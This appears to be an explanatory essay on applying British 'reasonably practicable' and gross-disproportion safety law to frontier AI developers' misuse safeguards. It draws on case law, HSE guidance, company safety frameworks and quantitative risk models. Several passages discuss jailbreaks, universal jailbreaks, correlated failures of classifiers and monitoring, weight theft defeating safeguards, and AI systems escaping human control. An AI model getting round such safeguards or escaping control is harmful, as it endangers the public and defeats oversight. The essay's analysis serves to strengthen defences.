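# Gross disproportion and reasonable practicability as tests of frontier AI safeguards

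## What "reasonably practicable" and "gross disproportion" mean

British health and safety law requires anyone whose work creates a risk to reduce that risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". The phrase is central to the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 and recurs in many sets of regulations. A company under this duty need not do everything that is physically possible, but it may decline a further safety measure only if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk that the measure would remove. This means the cost must far exceed the value of the extra safety.

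The standard is abbreviated in two ways. SFAIRP stands for the statutory words, "so far as is reasonably practicable", while ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", describes the level to which the risk must be reduced. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces this law in Great Britain alongside local authorities, says both require the same tests, though a prosecutor must use the phrase in the relevant statute. HSE calls the person or company under the duty the duty-holder.

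Judges and regulators developed the test for mines, factories and chemical plants. The proposal is to apply it to companies that build frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable that exist. Much of the difficulty is in applying ideas that made sense in those industries to AI.

### Edwards v National Coal Board

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along one of the mine's underground roads when a large part of its side fell and killed him. The rock had come away along a "glassy slant", a hard, slippery surface that does not bind with the material next to it. This one was a fossilised tree. *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law* (Gilles, 2002) recounts the litigation from the law report. Witnesses had seen glassy slants in that road before, though rarely, and the trial judge found that no inspection could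 have detected this one.

The claim was based on section 49 of the Coal Mines Act 1911, which required the owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. A case note by a legal advice charity, CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), describes this duty as absolute and says the owner could escape civil liability only by proving, under section 102(8), that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid the breach. The road was only 400 yards long, and timber already supported roughly half of it. The plaintiff argued that timber should have supported all of it.

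The Board replied that nothing had pointed to the defect. To guard against such hidden faults, it would have to prop or line every road in every mine, including the perfectly safe ones, which it called "an altogether impossible burden". The plaintiff's lawyers argued that cost was irrelevant and that the court should not even admit evidence of it. Their fallback argument, which Gilles thinks quite correct, was that if the court counted the expense of timbering all the mines, it also had to count all the miners whom the timber would protect.

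The Board won at trial but lost in the Court of Appeal in 1949. All three appeal judges accepted that disproportionate cost could be a defence, but they ruled against the Board because it had not proved that the cost was disproportionate.

HSE still quotes Lord Justice Asquith's formulation of the test. The owner must weigh the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice that the precautions would involve, "whether in money, time or trouble". He discharges the onus of proof if he shows a gross disproportion between them, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". Asquith added that the owner must do this weighing as of a time before the accident, based on what he knew or should have known then. Asquith was building on *Coltness Iron v Sharp* (1938), to which he added the word "gross". In that case, Lord Atkin excused a mine owner for leaving machinery unguarded during a few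 minutes of repairs because he thought the trouble and expense of any other protection "so disproportionate" to so brief a danger.

Lord Justice Tucker put the matter differently: "The greater the risk, no doubt, the less will be the weight" given to cost. On a modest reading, this means only that a given expense is smaller relative to a larger risk, as it would be in any comparison of costs and benefits. HSE reads it more strongly, to mean that as the risk grows, the duty-holder must spend more and also accept a higher ratio of cost to benefit before calling the disproportion gross. HSE concedes that no authoritative case law settles the point.

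The judges also disagreed about what to include in the comparison. Lord Justice Singleton, who would have preferred to leave expense out entirely, considered only the road where Edwards died and saw no reason why the Board could not have timbered the rest of it. Asquith was inclined to include all the roads, since nobody could predict where a slant would appear, but he found the evidence insufficient on either basis. Tucker looked mainly at the one road, but he would have listened to evidence of a plan to secure all of them in order of priority, because the Board had taken over the country's mines less than a year before the accident. The Board offered no such plan. A company that cites the expense of a precaution across its whole business therefore has to count the protection across its whole business as well, and the same applies to a safeguard on a family of AI models.

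### How the test differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

A standard cost-benefit analysis supports a measure only if its benefits outweigh its costs. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, reverses this presumption, so the duty-holder must adopt the measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A measure can therefore be compulsory even when its costs exceed its benefits. HSE gives two deliberately extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, whereas spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. Most real decisions fall between these, and HSE says it has no simple formula for them.

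Gilles places this approach between two others that English judges have considered: liability for creating a substantial, foreseeable risk, however hard it was to avoid, and liability only for failing to take precautions that were worth their cost. The disproportionate-cost approach allows courts to weigh cost against risk but, Gilles writes, "puts a thumb on the scales in favor of safety". Where a statute says "practicable" without "reasonably", the duty-holder must take every feasible precaution. Lord Diplock said of one such provision in 1974 that this held however much time, money and effort the precautions required.

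It is less clear how much the gross disproportion standard affects court decisions. Gilles found that English judges weigh risk against cost by impression and in words, with hardly any attempt at measurement. He suspects that the choice between plain balancing and the disproportionate-cost version makes little practical difference in most negligence cases. The lawyers in *Edwards* produced almost no figures. The calculations now associated with the test come from the regulator and safety engineers, and courts are free to depart from them.

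### The formula and a worked example

That arithmetic is short. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* divides the cost of a measure by its benefit and compares the result with a disproportion factor, the ratio above which the duty-holder may refuse:

refuse only if (cost ÷ benefit) > disproportion factor

A factor of 1 would turn this back into ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Any factor above 1 builds in the bias towards safety.

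HSE illustrates the calculation with a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. Analysts estimate its frequency at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. To calculate the value of eliminating the risk, HSE multiplies the number of casualties of each kind by a cash value per casualty, the yearly frequency and the 25 years. The cash values date from 2003 and cover human cost, lost output and medical costs.

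| Harm | Number | Value of preventing one | Expected loss over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| **Total** | | | **£9,283** |

On these values, the explosion would do about £37 million of harm. The chance of it happening during the plant's life is about 1 in 4,000, so the benefit of preventing it is only £9,283. HSE considers a disproportion factor above 10 unlikely here, and so concludes that it might be reasonably practicable to spend about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. A company that wanted to use a smaller factor would have to justify it.

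Suppose a valve would remove the danger entirely for £50,000, which is 5.4 times the benefit. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the valve, but with a disproportion factor of 10 the company has to fit it.

If the valve costs £150,000, the ratio is about 16, which exceeds the limit of ten by a factor of 1.6. HSE warns that the inputs to such a calculation may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, particularly for major accidents, which are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency well. An excess smaller than that uncertainty is not a compelling reason to refuse the valve, unless the analyst has already used the extreme value. If the true frequency were 1 in 10,000 a year, the benefit would rise to about £93,000, and the £150,000 valve would be well within the limit.

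HSE offers the example as a coarse screening method, and it leaves out discounting and inflation. A cost-benefit analysis does not by itself show that a risk is ALARP. HSE has not produced an algorithm for choosing the disproportion factor, and the duty-holder must defend the chosen factor in the circumstances of each case. The factor of 10 used for the plant does not indicate what factor would be right for an accident that could kill millions.

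### The limits on either side

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sets out two limits, and cost is weighed against risk mainly between them. Above the upper limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. HSE suggests setting this limit at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. Below about 1 in a million a year, the risk is "broadly acceptable" and HSE would not usually press for further reductions, although the duty to take reasonably practicable measures still applies.

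HSE meant these figures as guidelines. Separately, it regards the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. That figure came from a study of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, and HSE cautioned that it might not be valid for very different kinds of risk, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

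In June 2025 HSE said it was reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors, and it pointed readers to the National Archives for the old version. It was also preparing to republish the framework of limits as web pages and did not intend to change the principles. Neither the review nor the republication affects the *Edwards* judgment.

### Carrying the test over to AI models

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses a British government definition of frontier AI as general-purpose systems that can handle many kinds of task and are at least as capable as the most advanced models. The frontier moves as models improve. The companies that develop frontier systems would be the duty-holders under the proposal.

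The risks at issue are catastrophic. Criminals or hostile states might use a model to launch cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and terrorists might use one to acquire a biological weapon. A system might also escape human control and do large-scale harm. A safeguard is any measure that lowers such a risk, from filtering dangerous material out of the training data to restricting who may use the finished model.

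Koessler and colleagues mention ALARP as one of several possible criteria for accepting a risk, along with a fixed numerical threshold, the use of the best available technology, and the consent of the people affected. They focus on numerical thresholds. Their main reservation about these, which applies equally to ALARP, is that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They therefore advise companies to rely mainly on what a model can do when deciding whether it needs more protection. The calculation for the chemical plant began with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, and nobody has a comparable figure for a biological attack carried out with a model's help.

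British law already covers some uses of AI. HSE (2026) noted in the record of its January board meeting that duty-holders must identify and manage the risks in their workplaces, including those that their use of AI creates. An employer who installs an AI system on a production line is a familiar case for this law. Applying it to a developer whose model helps a stranger abroad to build a weapon would extend it further.

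For unfamiliar technology, which may lack established good practice, HSE advises the duty-holder to follow whatever good practice exists and then ask what more could reduce the risk. HSE presumes that the duty-holder will take those further measures too, and goes back to comparing risk with sacrifice to confirm this.

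## Listing the safeguards and comparing them with good practice

A developer applying the test first lists the measures it could take, then considers the sacrifice each would require. These steps correspond to the two words of the statutory phrase "reasonably practicable". "Practicable" concerns whether people know of a measure and could carry it out. "Reasonably" adds the sacrifice and the test of gross disproportion.

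In 1953 the Court of Appeal considered how much knowledge "practicable" requires, in a case about dust and fumes. The employer argued that it had fitted an extractor as soon as anyone thought of the idea. According to a legal blog post, *Adsett v K & L Steel Founders and Engineers Ltd* (2010), the court found the employer not liable, because a measure becomes practicable only when people in the field, especially experts, know of it and the industry can apply it. The standard was "current knowledge and invention". On this reading, a developer need not use a safeguard that nobody has devised, but if researchers know how to build one, the developer cannot leave it off its list just because competitors do without it.

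### The measures open to a developer

The list below gives the main measures in roughly the order a developer would reach them. Each entry names a company that used the measure in 2025, because a developer can hardly call a measure infeasible while a competitor is using it.

| Stage | Measure | A developer that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Remove hazardous biological material before training | OpenAI, for its gpt-oss models |
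| Training | Train the model to withhold dangerous help | OpenAI, for GPT-5 |
| Testing | Run trials of how much the model helps novices with dangerous tasks | Anthropic, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Input and output classifiers | Have separate models screen requests and answers, and block dangerous ones | Anthropic, for Claude Opus 4 |
| User vetting | Check identity documents before giving access to advanced models | OpenAI, for organisations building on its models |
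| Monitoring | Search usage for signs of misuse and close the accounts | Anthropic, against a cyber-espionage group |
| Security of the weights | Cap the rate at which data can leave the servers, so that copying a very large model takes long enough to notice | Anthropic, from the release of Claude Opus 4 |
| Incident response | Withdraw a faulty version | OpenAI, for an update to GPT-4o |

Most of these entries rest on the companies' own accounts, which show that a measure is feasible but not how well it works. A measure that is feasible for one developer may not be feasible for another. Classifiers, vetting and monitoring all depend on the developer controlling the servers that run the model. Anyone can download, alter and run an open-weight model, so users can leave out the classifiers, and nobody can recall the copies. Filtering the training data still works for open-weight models such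 as gpt-oss, because the removed material never reaches the model.

The table is also mostly about misuse. It is much less useful against the risk of a system escaping human control, where many companies have research plans rather than finished safeguards. A complete list would include withholding the model.

Where several options pass the cost test, HSE expects the duty-holder to adopt the one, or the combination, that leaves the lowest residual risk (the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place). It will not accept a less protective option on the grounds that it is much cheaper. A developer therefore has to consider the safeguards on its list, such as classifiers and vetting, together as well as separately.

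### HSE's rules on good practice

In most industries, others have already worked through such a list, so the duty-holder does not have to start from scratch. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as standards for controlling risk that HSE has judged to satisfy the law when applied properly to a relevant case. Approved Codes of Practice have the strongest legal standing. If a prosecutor proves that a company did not follow the relevant part of a code, the court will find the company at fault unless it shows that it complied with the law in some other way. HSE may also recognise technical standards, guidance from other government departments and trade bodies, and unwritten practice that an industry has defined well enough.

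An example from the pipeline industry is *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from UKOPA, the association of companies that run Britain's onshore pipelines. UKOPA presents the guide as the industry's current good practice, but tells operators to adopt better techniques once they are proven, without waiting for a new edition.

HSE treats relevant good practice as the minimum. A company may control the risk in another way if it can assure HSE that the risk is no greater than good practice would have left. HSE rejects any cost-benefit analysis used to argue against relevant good practice unless the company demonstrates "unequivocally" that its alternative is at least as effective. The £150,000 valve at the chemical plant, for example, cost about 16 times its benefit. If such valves were established good practice at similar plants, the company could not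 use that ratio to justify leaving the valve out.

For everyday hazards, following good practice is usually enough. The people who established it have already weighed the risk, cost and technical feasibility, so the duty-holder need not do so again, although the legal duty remains. Good practice is a less reliable guide where one event could harm large numbers of people and the circumstances fall partly outside existing guidance. In such cases, HSE may require additional measures, and it gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that a failure is improbable. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for inspectors of hazardous installations, also states that most guidance for onshore industries does not deal adequately with risks to the public. This limitation is relevant to frontier AI because nearly all the risk from a biological attack planned with a model's help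 falls on the public rather than the developer's staff.

HSE also warns that a practice can be universal in an industry and still not be good practice. A higher standard can become reasonably practicable as technology improves, costs fall, or people learn more about the hazard. Before HSE recognises a practice, it must be satisfied that the practice accounts for the danger to society as well as to individuals. It also looks for practices that use inherent safety and engineering controls as much as possible and rely as little as possible on procedures and protective equipment.

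HSE's order of preference was written for physical plant and applies only loosely to AI. Keeping hazardous material out of the training data comes closest to eliminating a hazard at its source. A classifier is something like a machine guard. Asking staff to review suspicious conversations is a procedure, and a developer that relied on this alone would have to explain why it could not act earlier in the process.

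### When a whole industry does too little

The classic authority for distrusting an industry's usual practice is an American case, *The T. J. Hooper*. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale blew up and two of the barges sank off New Jersey. Neither tug carried an adequate radio receiver. Hand (1932) records the trial judge's finding that the tugs were unseaworthy without radios, and that with them they would have received warnings in time to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater.

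The owner of the tugs appealed and lost. According to Casebriefs, a site that summarises cases for law students, the tug trade had no settled custom about radios, which only some tugs carried. But a suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it received weather forecasts twice a day. Judge Learned Hand accepted that prudence usually matches common practice, but said that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must in the end decide what the law requires. Later judges still quote his remark, reproduced in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

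The remark went further than the facts required, since some tugs did carry radios. The case is therefore strongest as authority against a company that omits a cheap safeguard some of its competitors already use, a common situation in AI. It is weaker authority for requiring a measure that nobody uses, and it does not bind a British court.

British judges have been more lenient towards employers who followed the accepted standard, at least where the government had set it. Mrs Baker lost some of her hearing after working in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory where, between 1971 and 1989, the noise averaged 85 to 90 decibels over a working day. In 1972 the Department of Employment had published a code recommending a limit of 90 decibels. In *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held by three votes to two that an ordinary employer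 could rely on that code until the late 1980s, when a proposed European directive with a lower limit became generally known. The court gave employers two more years to put protection in place, so Mrs Baker's employer was not liable for the period before 1990.

Part of the claim rested on a statutory duty to keep workplaces safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had treated safety as an objective standard that did not change with the opinions of the day. The Supreme Court majority disagreed and judged both "safe" and "reasonably practicable" by the general knowledge and standards of the time. The two dissenting judges thought employers should have known by the late 1970s that noise below 90 decibels could damage hearing, and that they could have provided ear protection at moderate cost. Woods (2011), in *Case Comment*, concluded that the decision effectively ended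 claims over such noise levels between 1978 and 1990.

The majority made an exception for two of the companies in the litigation, which understood by the beginning of 1983 that noise below the official limit would harm some workers. They could not rely on the code for as long as the others, and their potential liability began in 1985. Brightmine's *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold (Bolts and Nuts) Ltd* summarises a similar ruling from 1968, that an employer may follow recognised practice unless it is clearly bad, but must keep up with developing knowledge, and may have to take more than average precautions if it knows more than average about the risk. The exception matters for AI because frontier developers test their own unreleased models and often know things about them that no outsider does. A company whose testers have found an easy way round its classifiers could not defend them for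 long by pointing out that everyone else uses similar ones.

*Baker* is consistent with HSE's warning about universal practice, because the employers were following official guidance and not merely each other. But it softens the duty to keep good practice under review, since an ordinary employer could follow an ageing code until better information became widely known. HSE wrote its guidelines before the decision. The two-year allowance suited factories better than it would suit AI, where developers may release several generations of models in that time.

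### Whether frontier AI has good practice yet

HSE has not issued an Approved Code of Practice for frontier models, so the nearest thing to a shared standard is the developers' own frontier safety policies. In these, each company describes the dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such a policy, and four joined later. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares the twelve policies published by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

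All twelve policies contain some safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a procedure for updates. Eleven cover the security of the weights, and nine set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company must strengthen its protection. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give them for halting development. Only seven include a commitment to tests that bring out everything the model can do. The omission in the other five is serious because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, and every later step depends on the result.

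These counts exaggerate the agreement. METR records whether a policy contains an element, but the content of that element varies a great deal between policies. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons is based on how much a model helps people with basic technical training, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's is based on the additional harm expected compared with a world without generative AI. Cohere's policy deals with malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and barely covers the catastrophes that the other policies address. A regulator could use the comparison to list the subjects a good standard ought to cover, but would still have to decide how much protection to require for each.

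In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much the same twelve companies had promised. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They drew up 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A company scored zero on a criterion if its document did not mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One or two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

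Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies had no process for discovering kinds of risk they had not already listed, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The companies' plans for models that escape control were mostly research directions. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and the median company scored zero on having a dedicated executive for risk.

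A low score shows that an outsider cannot tell from the document what the company will do, or later prove that it failed to do it, but not that the safeguards are missing. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks and ignored model cards, the reports that developers publish about individual models. Every example in the table of measures above comes from Anthropic or OpenAI, yet neither company reached 50% in any of the four groups. Scores can also overstate a company's safeguards. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. A company also earns credit for having a threshold even if it is set too high to catch anything.

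The rankings are less reliable than the overall finding. Meta scored slightly above Google DeepMind here, but another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it looked at different evidence. SaferAI had also helped G42, an Emirati technology company, write the framework that came third. Both this study and METR's used a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026, so neither describes its current commitments.

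The study's most useful figure for the British test is 54%, the score a company would get by copying the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. That is three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and the best provisions together would earn 75%. Stelling and colleagues argue that one company's commitment to a measure is evidence against a competitor who calls it impractical, as the radios on other tugs were. A commitment is weaker evidence than a working radio, though, and nobody has costed the full set of provisions. Each company should still have to justify refusing any of them.

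A company that copied the leaders would still have gaps in its safeguards. No company scored above 10% on searching for unfamiliar risks, yet as early as 2022 Anthropic had described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of dangers. Experts therefore know how to do this kind of testing, which is what *Adsett* required of a practicable measure, even though none of the twelve frameworks contains a proper commitment to it.

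Under HSE's definition, good practice must be recognised by the regulator, and no frontier AI practice has that recognition in Britain. The field has established techniques, and developers' policies share some headings. But a developer could not defend itself by pointing to its competitors' policies in the way the employers in *Baker* pointed to the 1972 code.

### "State of the art" in the EU Code of Practice

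The European Union has gone further towards an official standard. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, broadly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company can show it complies by signing the Code of Practice, which obliges it to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The Commission published the Code in July 2025.

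Signatories to the Code must adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework and carry out model evaluations that are at least state of the art. The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best available for assessing and reducing systemic risk, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. (The phrase has a different role in the Act's rules for high-risk systems.) The Code's examples of safety measures include filtering training data, training models to refuse, screening inputs and outputs, and restricting access to vetted users, so an official document now covers much of the inventory above.

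The "state of the art" wording has an advantage over a standard based on custom, because the state of the art could advance before any company had adopted the improvement, for example if a university group published a better classifier. HSE's minimum is lower. It asks only for good practice as a starting point and uses "best practice" for a standard above what the law requires. But the British duty continues beyond that minimum until the cost of further measures is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Under a benchmark that follows technical progress alone, a developer at the forefront could claim to have done enough, even if a large risk remained that more money would reduce.

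The developers also heavily influence where the forefront lies. They hold the most capable models, employ many of the people who study how to safeguard them, and decide what to publish. Best practice in the Code depends directly on what they accept. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies already measure their own risk against that of competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any one company appearing to lag. They also found commitments that had weakened from one version to the next without a clear justification.

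Fines can add to the problem by giving companies a reason to promise less. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of it. The EU Code guards against this in places, because some of its requirements do not depend on what companies already do. METR quotes one that obliges signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so a company has to describe a more dangerous model before it has one to sell.

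An industry can write its own good practice without corrupting it, as the pipeline operators do, provided that someone outside the industry decides whether it is good enough. In Britain, HSE decides this, subject to the courts. An inspector of AI developers would have to know what each company does as well as what it has published, because a safeguard that one developer keeps secret cannot serve as evidence of what its competitors could do.

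## Estimating how much risk a safeguard removes

Since no regulator has recognised good practice for frontier AI, a developer has to estimate how much risk each safeguard removes and compare that with the sacrifice the safeguard requires. For misuse, the developer needs the number of attempts a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, the chance that it succeeds with an unprotected model, the share of the model's help that the safeguard stops, and the harm from each success.

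A hypothetical developer is deciding whether to add classifiers to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The figures are illustrative, not estimates of the real danger.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.1% |
| Chance with the unprotected model | 0.3% |
| Share of the model's help that the classifiers stop | 90% |
| Chance with the protected model | 0.12% |
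| Successes prevented a year | 0.018 |
| Deaths per success | 1,000 |
| **Expected deaths prevented a year** | **18** |

The unprotected model raises the chance of success by 0.2 percentage points. The classifiers take away 90% of that increase, or 0.18 points, which brings the chance down to 0.12%. Over ten attempts a year this makes 0.018 fewer successes, or about one fewer every 55 years:

attempts × increase in chance × share stopped × deaths per success = 10 × 0.2% × 90% × 1,000 = 18 deaths a year

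The 18 is a long-run average. In almost any single year, nobody would die with or without the classifiers.

The classifiers do not reduce the 0.1% chance of success that attackers would have without the model, which accounts for ten expected deaths a year. The protected model adds only the two expected deaths that come from help that gets past the classifiers. Because the inputs are multiplied together, a tenfold error in the number of attempts makes the final estimate wrong by the same factor.

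### Attempts and harm

Nobody has a reliable count of attempts to make biological weapons. Cybercrime is much more common, but the data on it are also poor, because attackers reveal little about their failures and victims may hide an attack or never notice it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success, much as the invented example does.

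*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the procedure. Analysts first estimate each factor for attackers who use little or no AI. They then ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score on tests of hacking ability. Finally, they draw many random values from the experts' ranges to see how widely the total could vary.

With the AI systems of late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attacks, and in others it made attacks more successful or more damaging. The invented example leaves out any increase in the number of attacks, because it fixes attempts at ten. If five more people would try with the unprotected model but not with the classifiers in place, the classifiers would prevent 0.033 successful attempts a year instead of 0.018.

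Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, about ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other scenarios, a language model simulated five experts, and one human checked its answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected much larger increases in total risk than the simulated ones did, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so their results concern the danger of an unprotected model and do not estimate how much risk any safeguard would remove.

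The harm per successful attack is just as uncertain, and an average can mislead. If one successful attack in a thousand killed ten million people, that single case would add 10,000 deaths to the average. The estimate would then depend mostly on the rarest outcome, for which there is the least evidence.

### How much a model helps a novice

The best public evidence on the chance of success comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, but only half could use AI, and that half had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI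 with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial is therefore evidence about the unprotected model, the third line of the table.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Pooling the results across tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a slight reduction in the chance of success and more than a doubling. People with AI tended to get further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the stage was larger with AI than without it.

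The invented example assumes that the model triples the chance of success, which is above the top of that interval. With a multiplier of 1.4 for the whole attempt, the classifiers would prevent about four deaths a year instead of 18, and with 2.62 they would prevent about 15. But a developer that used the lower figure to refuse a safeguard would be relying on weak evidence, because so few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence.

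The trial also provides little evidence about the 0.1% baseline. The researchers provided a working laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not require anyone to join the steps into a complete project. A real attacker would have to manage all of this unaided and in secret.

The trial also does not establish what newer models can do. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. More practised users with better models and specialised biology tools might gain much more. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The trial did not include trained biologists, who would know better what to ask and which answers to distrust.

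### How much of the help a safeguard stops

A developer cannot get the 90% figure by counting how many dangerous test requests its classifiers block, because an attacker whose request fails can try again. The risk removed depends on how much useful help a determined person eventually gets and how long it takes to get it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked on measuring how much risk safeguards remove. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* (2025) sets out a five-step plan. A developer states which threat the safeguards must prevent, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence on them in two steps, and assembles the results into an argument. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives a worked example of such an argument, known as a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is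 safe enough for a stated use.

In that example, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, have a hypothetical developer pay skilled testers to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer records how long each tester takes to get each answer, and adds time for the accounts that a real attacker would lose to bans. It then calculates the expected harm in a year:

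expected harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the damage from a success, *p(t)* is the chance of succeeding after spending time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how much time different attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards reduce risk by delaying attackers. If evading them adds ten weeks, many attackers will give up before they reach the chance of success they would have had without the safeguards.

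Clymer and colleagues use this formula to calculate how much risk the protected model adds compared with no model, and check whether that is below a threshold. In the invented example, the added risk is two deaths a year. The British test also requires the difference in risk between the unprotected and protected models, which is 18 deaths a year and can be calculated from the same inputs. A developer could be comfortably below its threshold and still have to add another safeguard because it would cost little relative to the risk it removed.

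The method assumes that testers are at least as capable and motivated as attackers, and that the test requests resemble what attackers would ask. It suits harmful projects that take weeks or months. Where a few answers could cause great harm, a developer may not have time to respond, and the researchers leave that problem open. They call their formula a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

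A safeguard can also stop working after release. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for any request. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers needed time to use the help. The developer in their example promises to fix such a failure or restrict access within one month. In the biological example, classifiers that blocked 90% of the help for nine months and none for the other three would block an average of 67.5% over the year. On that simple average, they would prevent 13.5 deaths instead of 18.

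A developer also cannot rely on a competitor's estimate of how much risk a safeguard removes. The research organisation FAR.AI tested safeguards against widely accessible jailbreaks for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found large differences between companies and between subjects such as weapons and hacking. Some systems resisted every type of jailbreak in the tests, but several frontier models fell short of FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard.

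### Safeguards that fail together

Developers usually combine several safeguards, but multiplying their failure rates is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the hypothetical developer adds monitoring that would also stop 90% of the help if used alone. If the two safeguards failed independently, 10% of 10%, or 1%, of the help would get through.

But the attackers who get past the classifiers are not typical. They may be more skilled, or may disguise their requests in a way that also fools the monitoring. If half of the help that passes the classifiers also passes the monitoring, 5% gets through, five times the result of the simple multiplication. The correct calculation uses the second safeguard's failure rate in cases where the first has already failed. Murray and colleagues apply the same rule to cyberattacks, asking experts how likely an attacker is to complete each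 step after completing the one before.

Two expected deaths a year remain after the classifiers. If the safeguards fail independently, the monitoring prevents 1.8 of them, but if they share weaknesses as described, it prevents only one. Assuming independence therefore makes the monitoring look more valuable than it is. It also makes a third safeguard look less valuable than it is, because the developer believes that only 0.2 deaths a year remain when the true figure is one. The developer could then reject the third safeguard as grossly disproportionate even though the law requires it.

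A single event can defeat many safeguards at once. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that someone with access to a model's weights may be able to circumvent many of the measures against misuse. This applies to a thief as much as to the user of an open-weight model. Securing the weights therefore removes more risk than it would appear to if assessed on its own, because the benefit of the other safeguards depends on it.

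### What expert judgement can support

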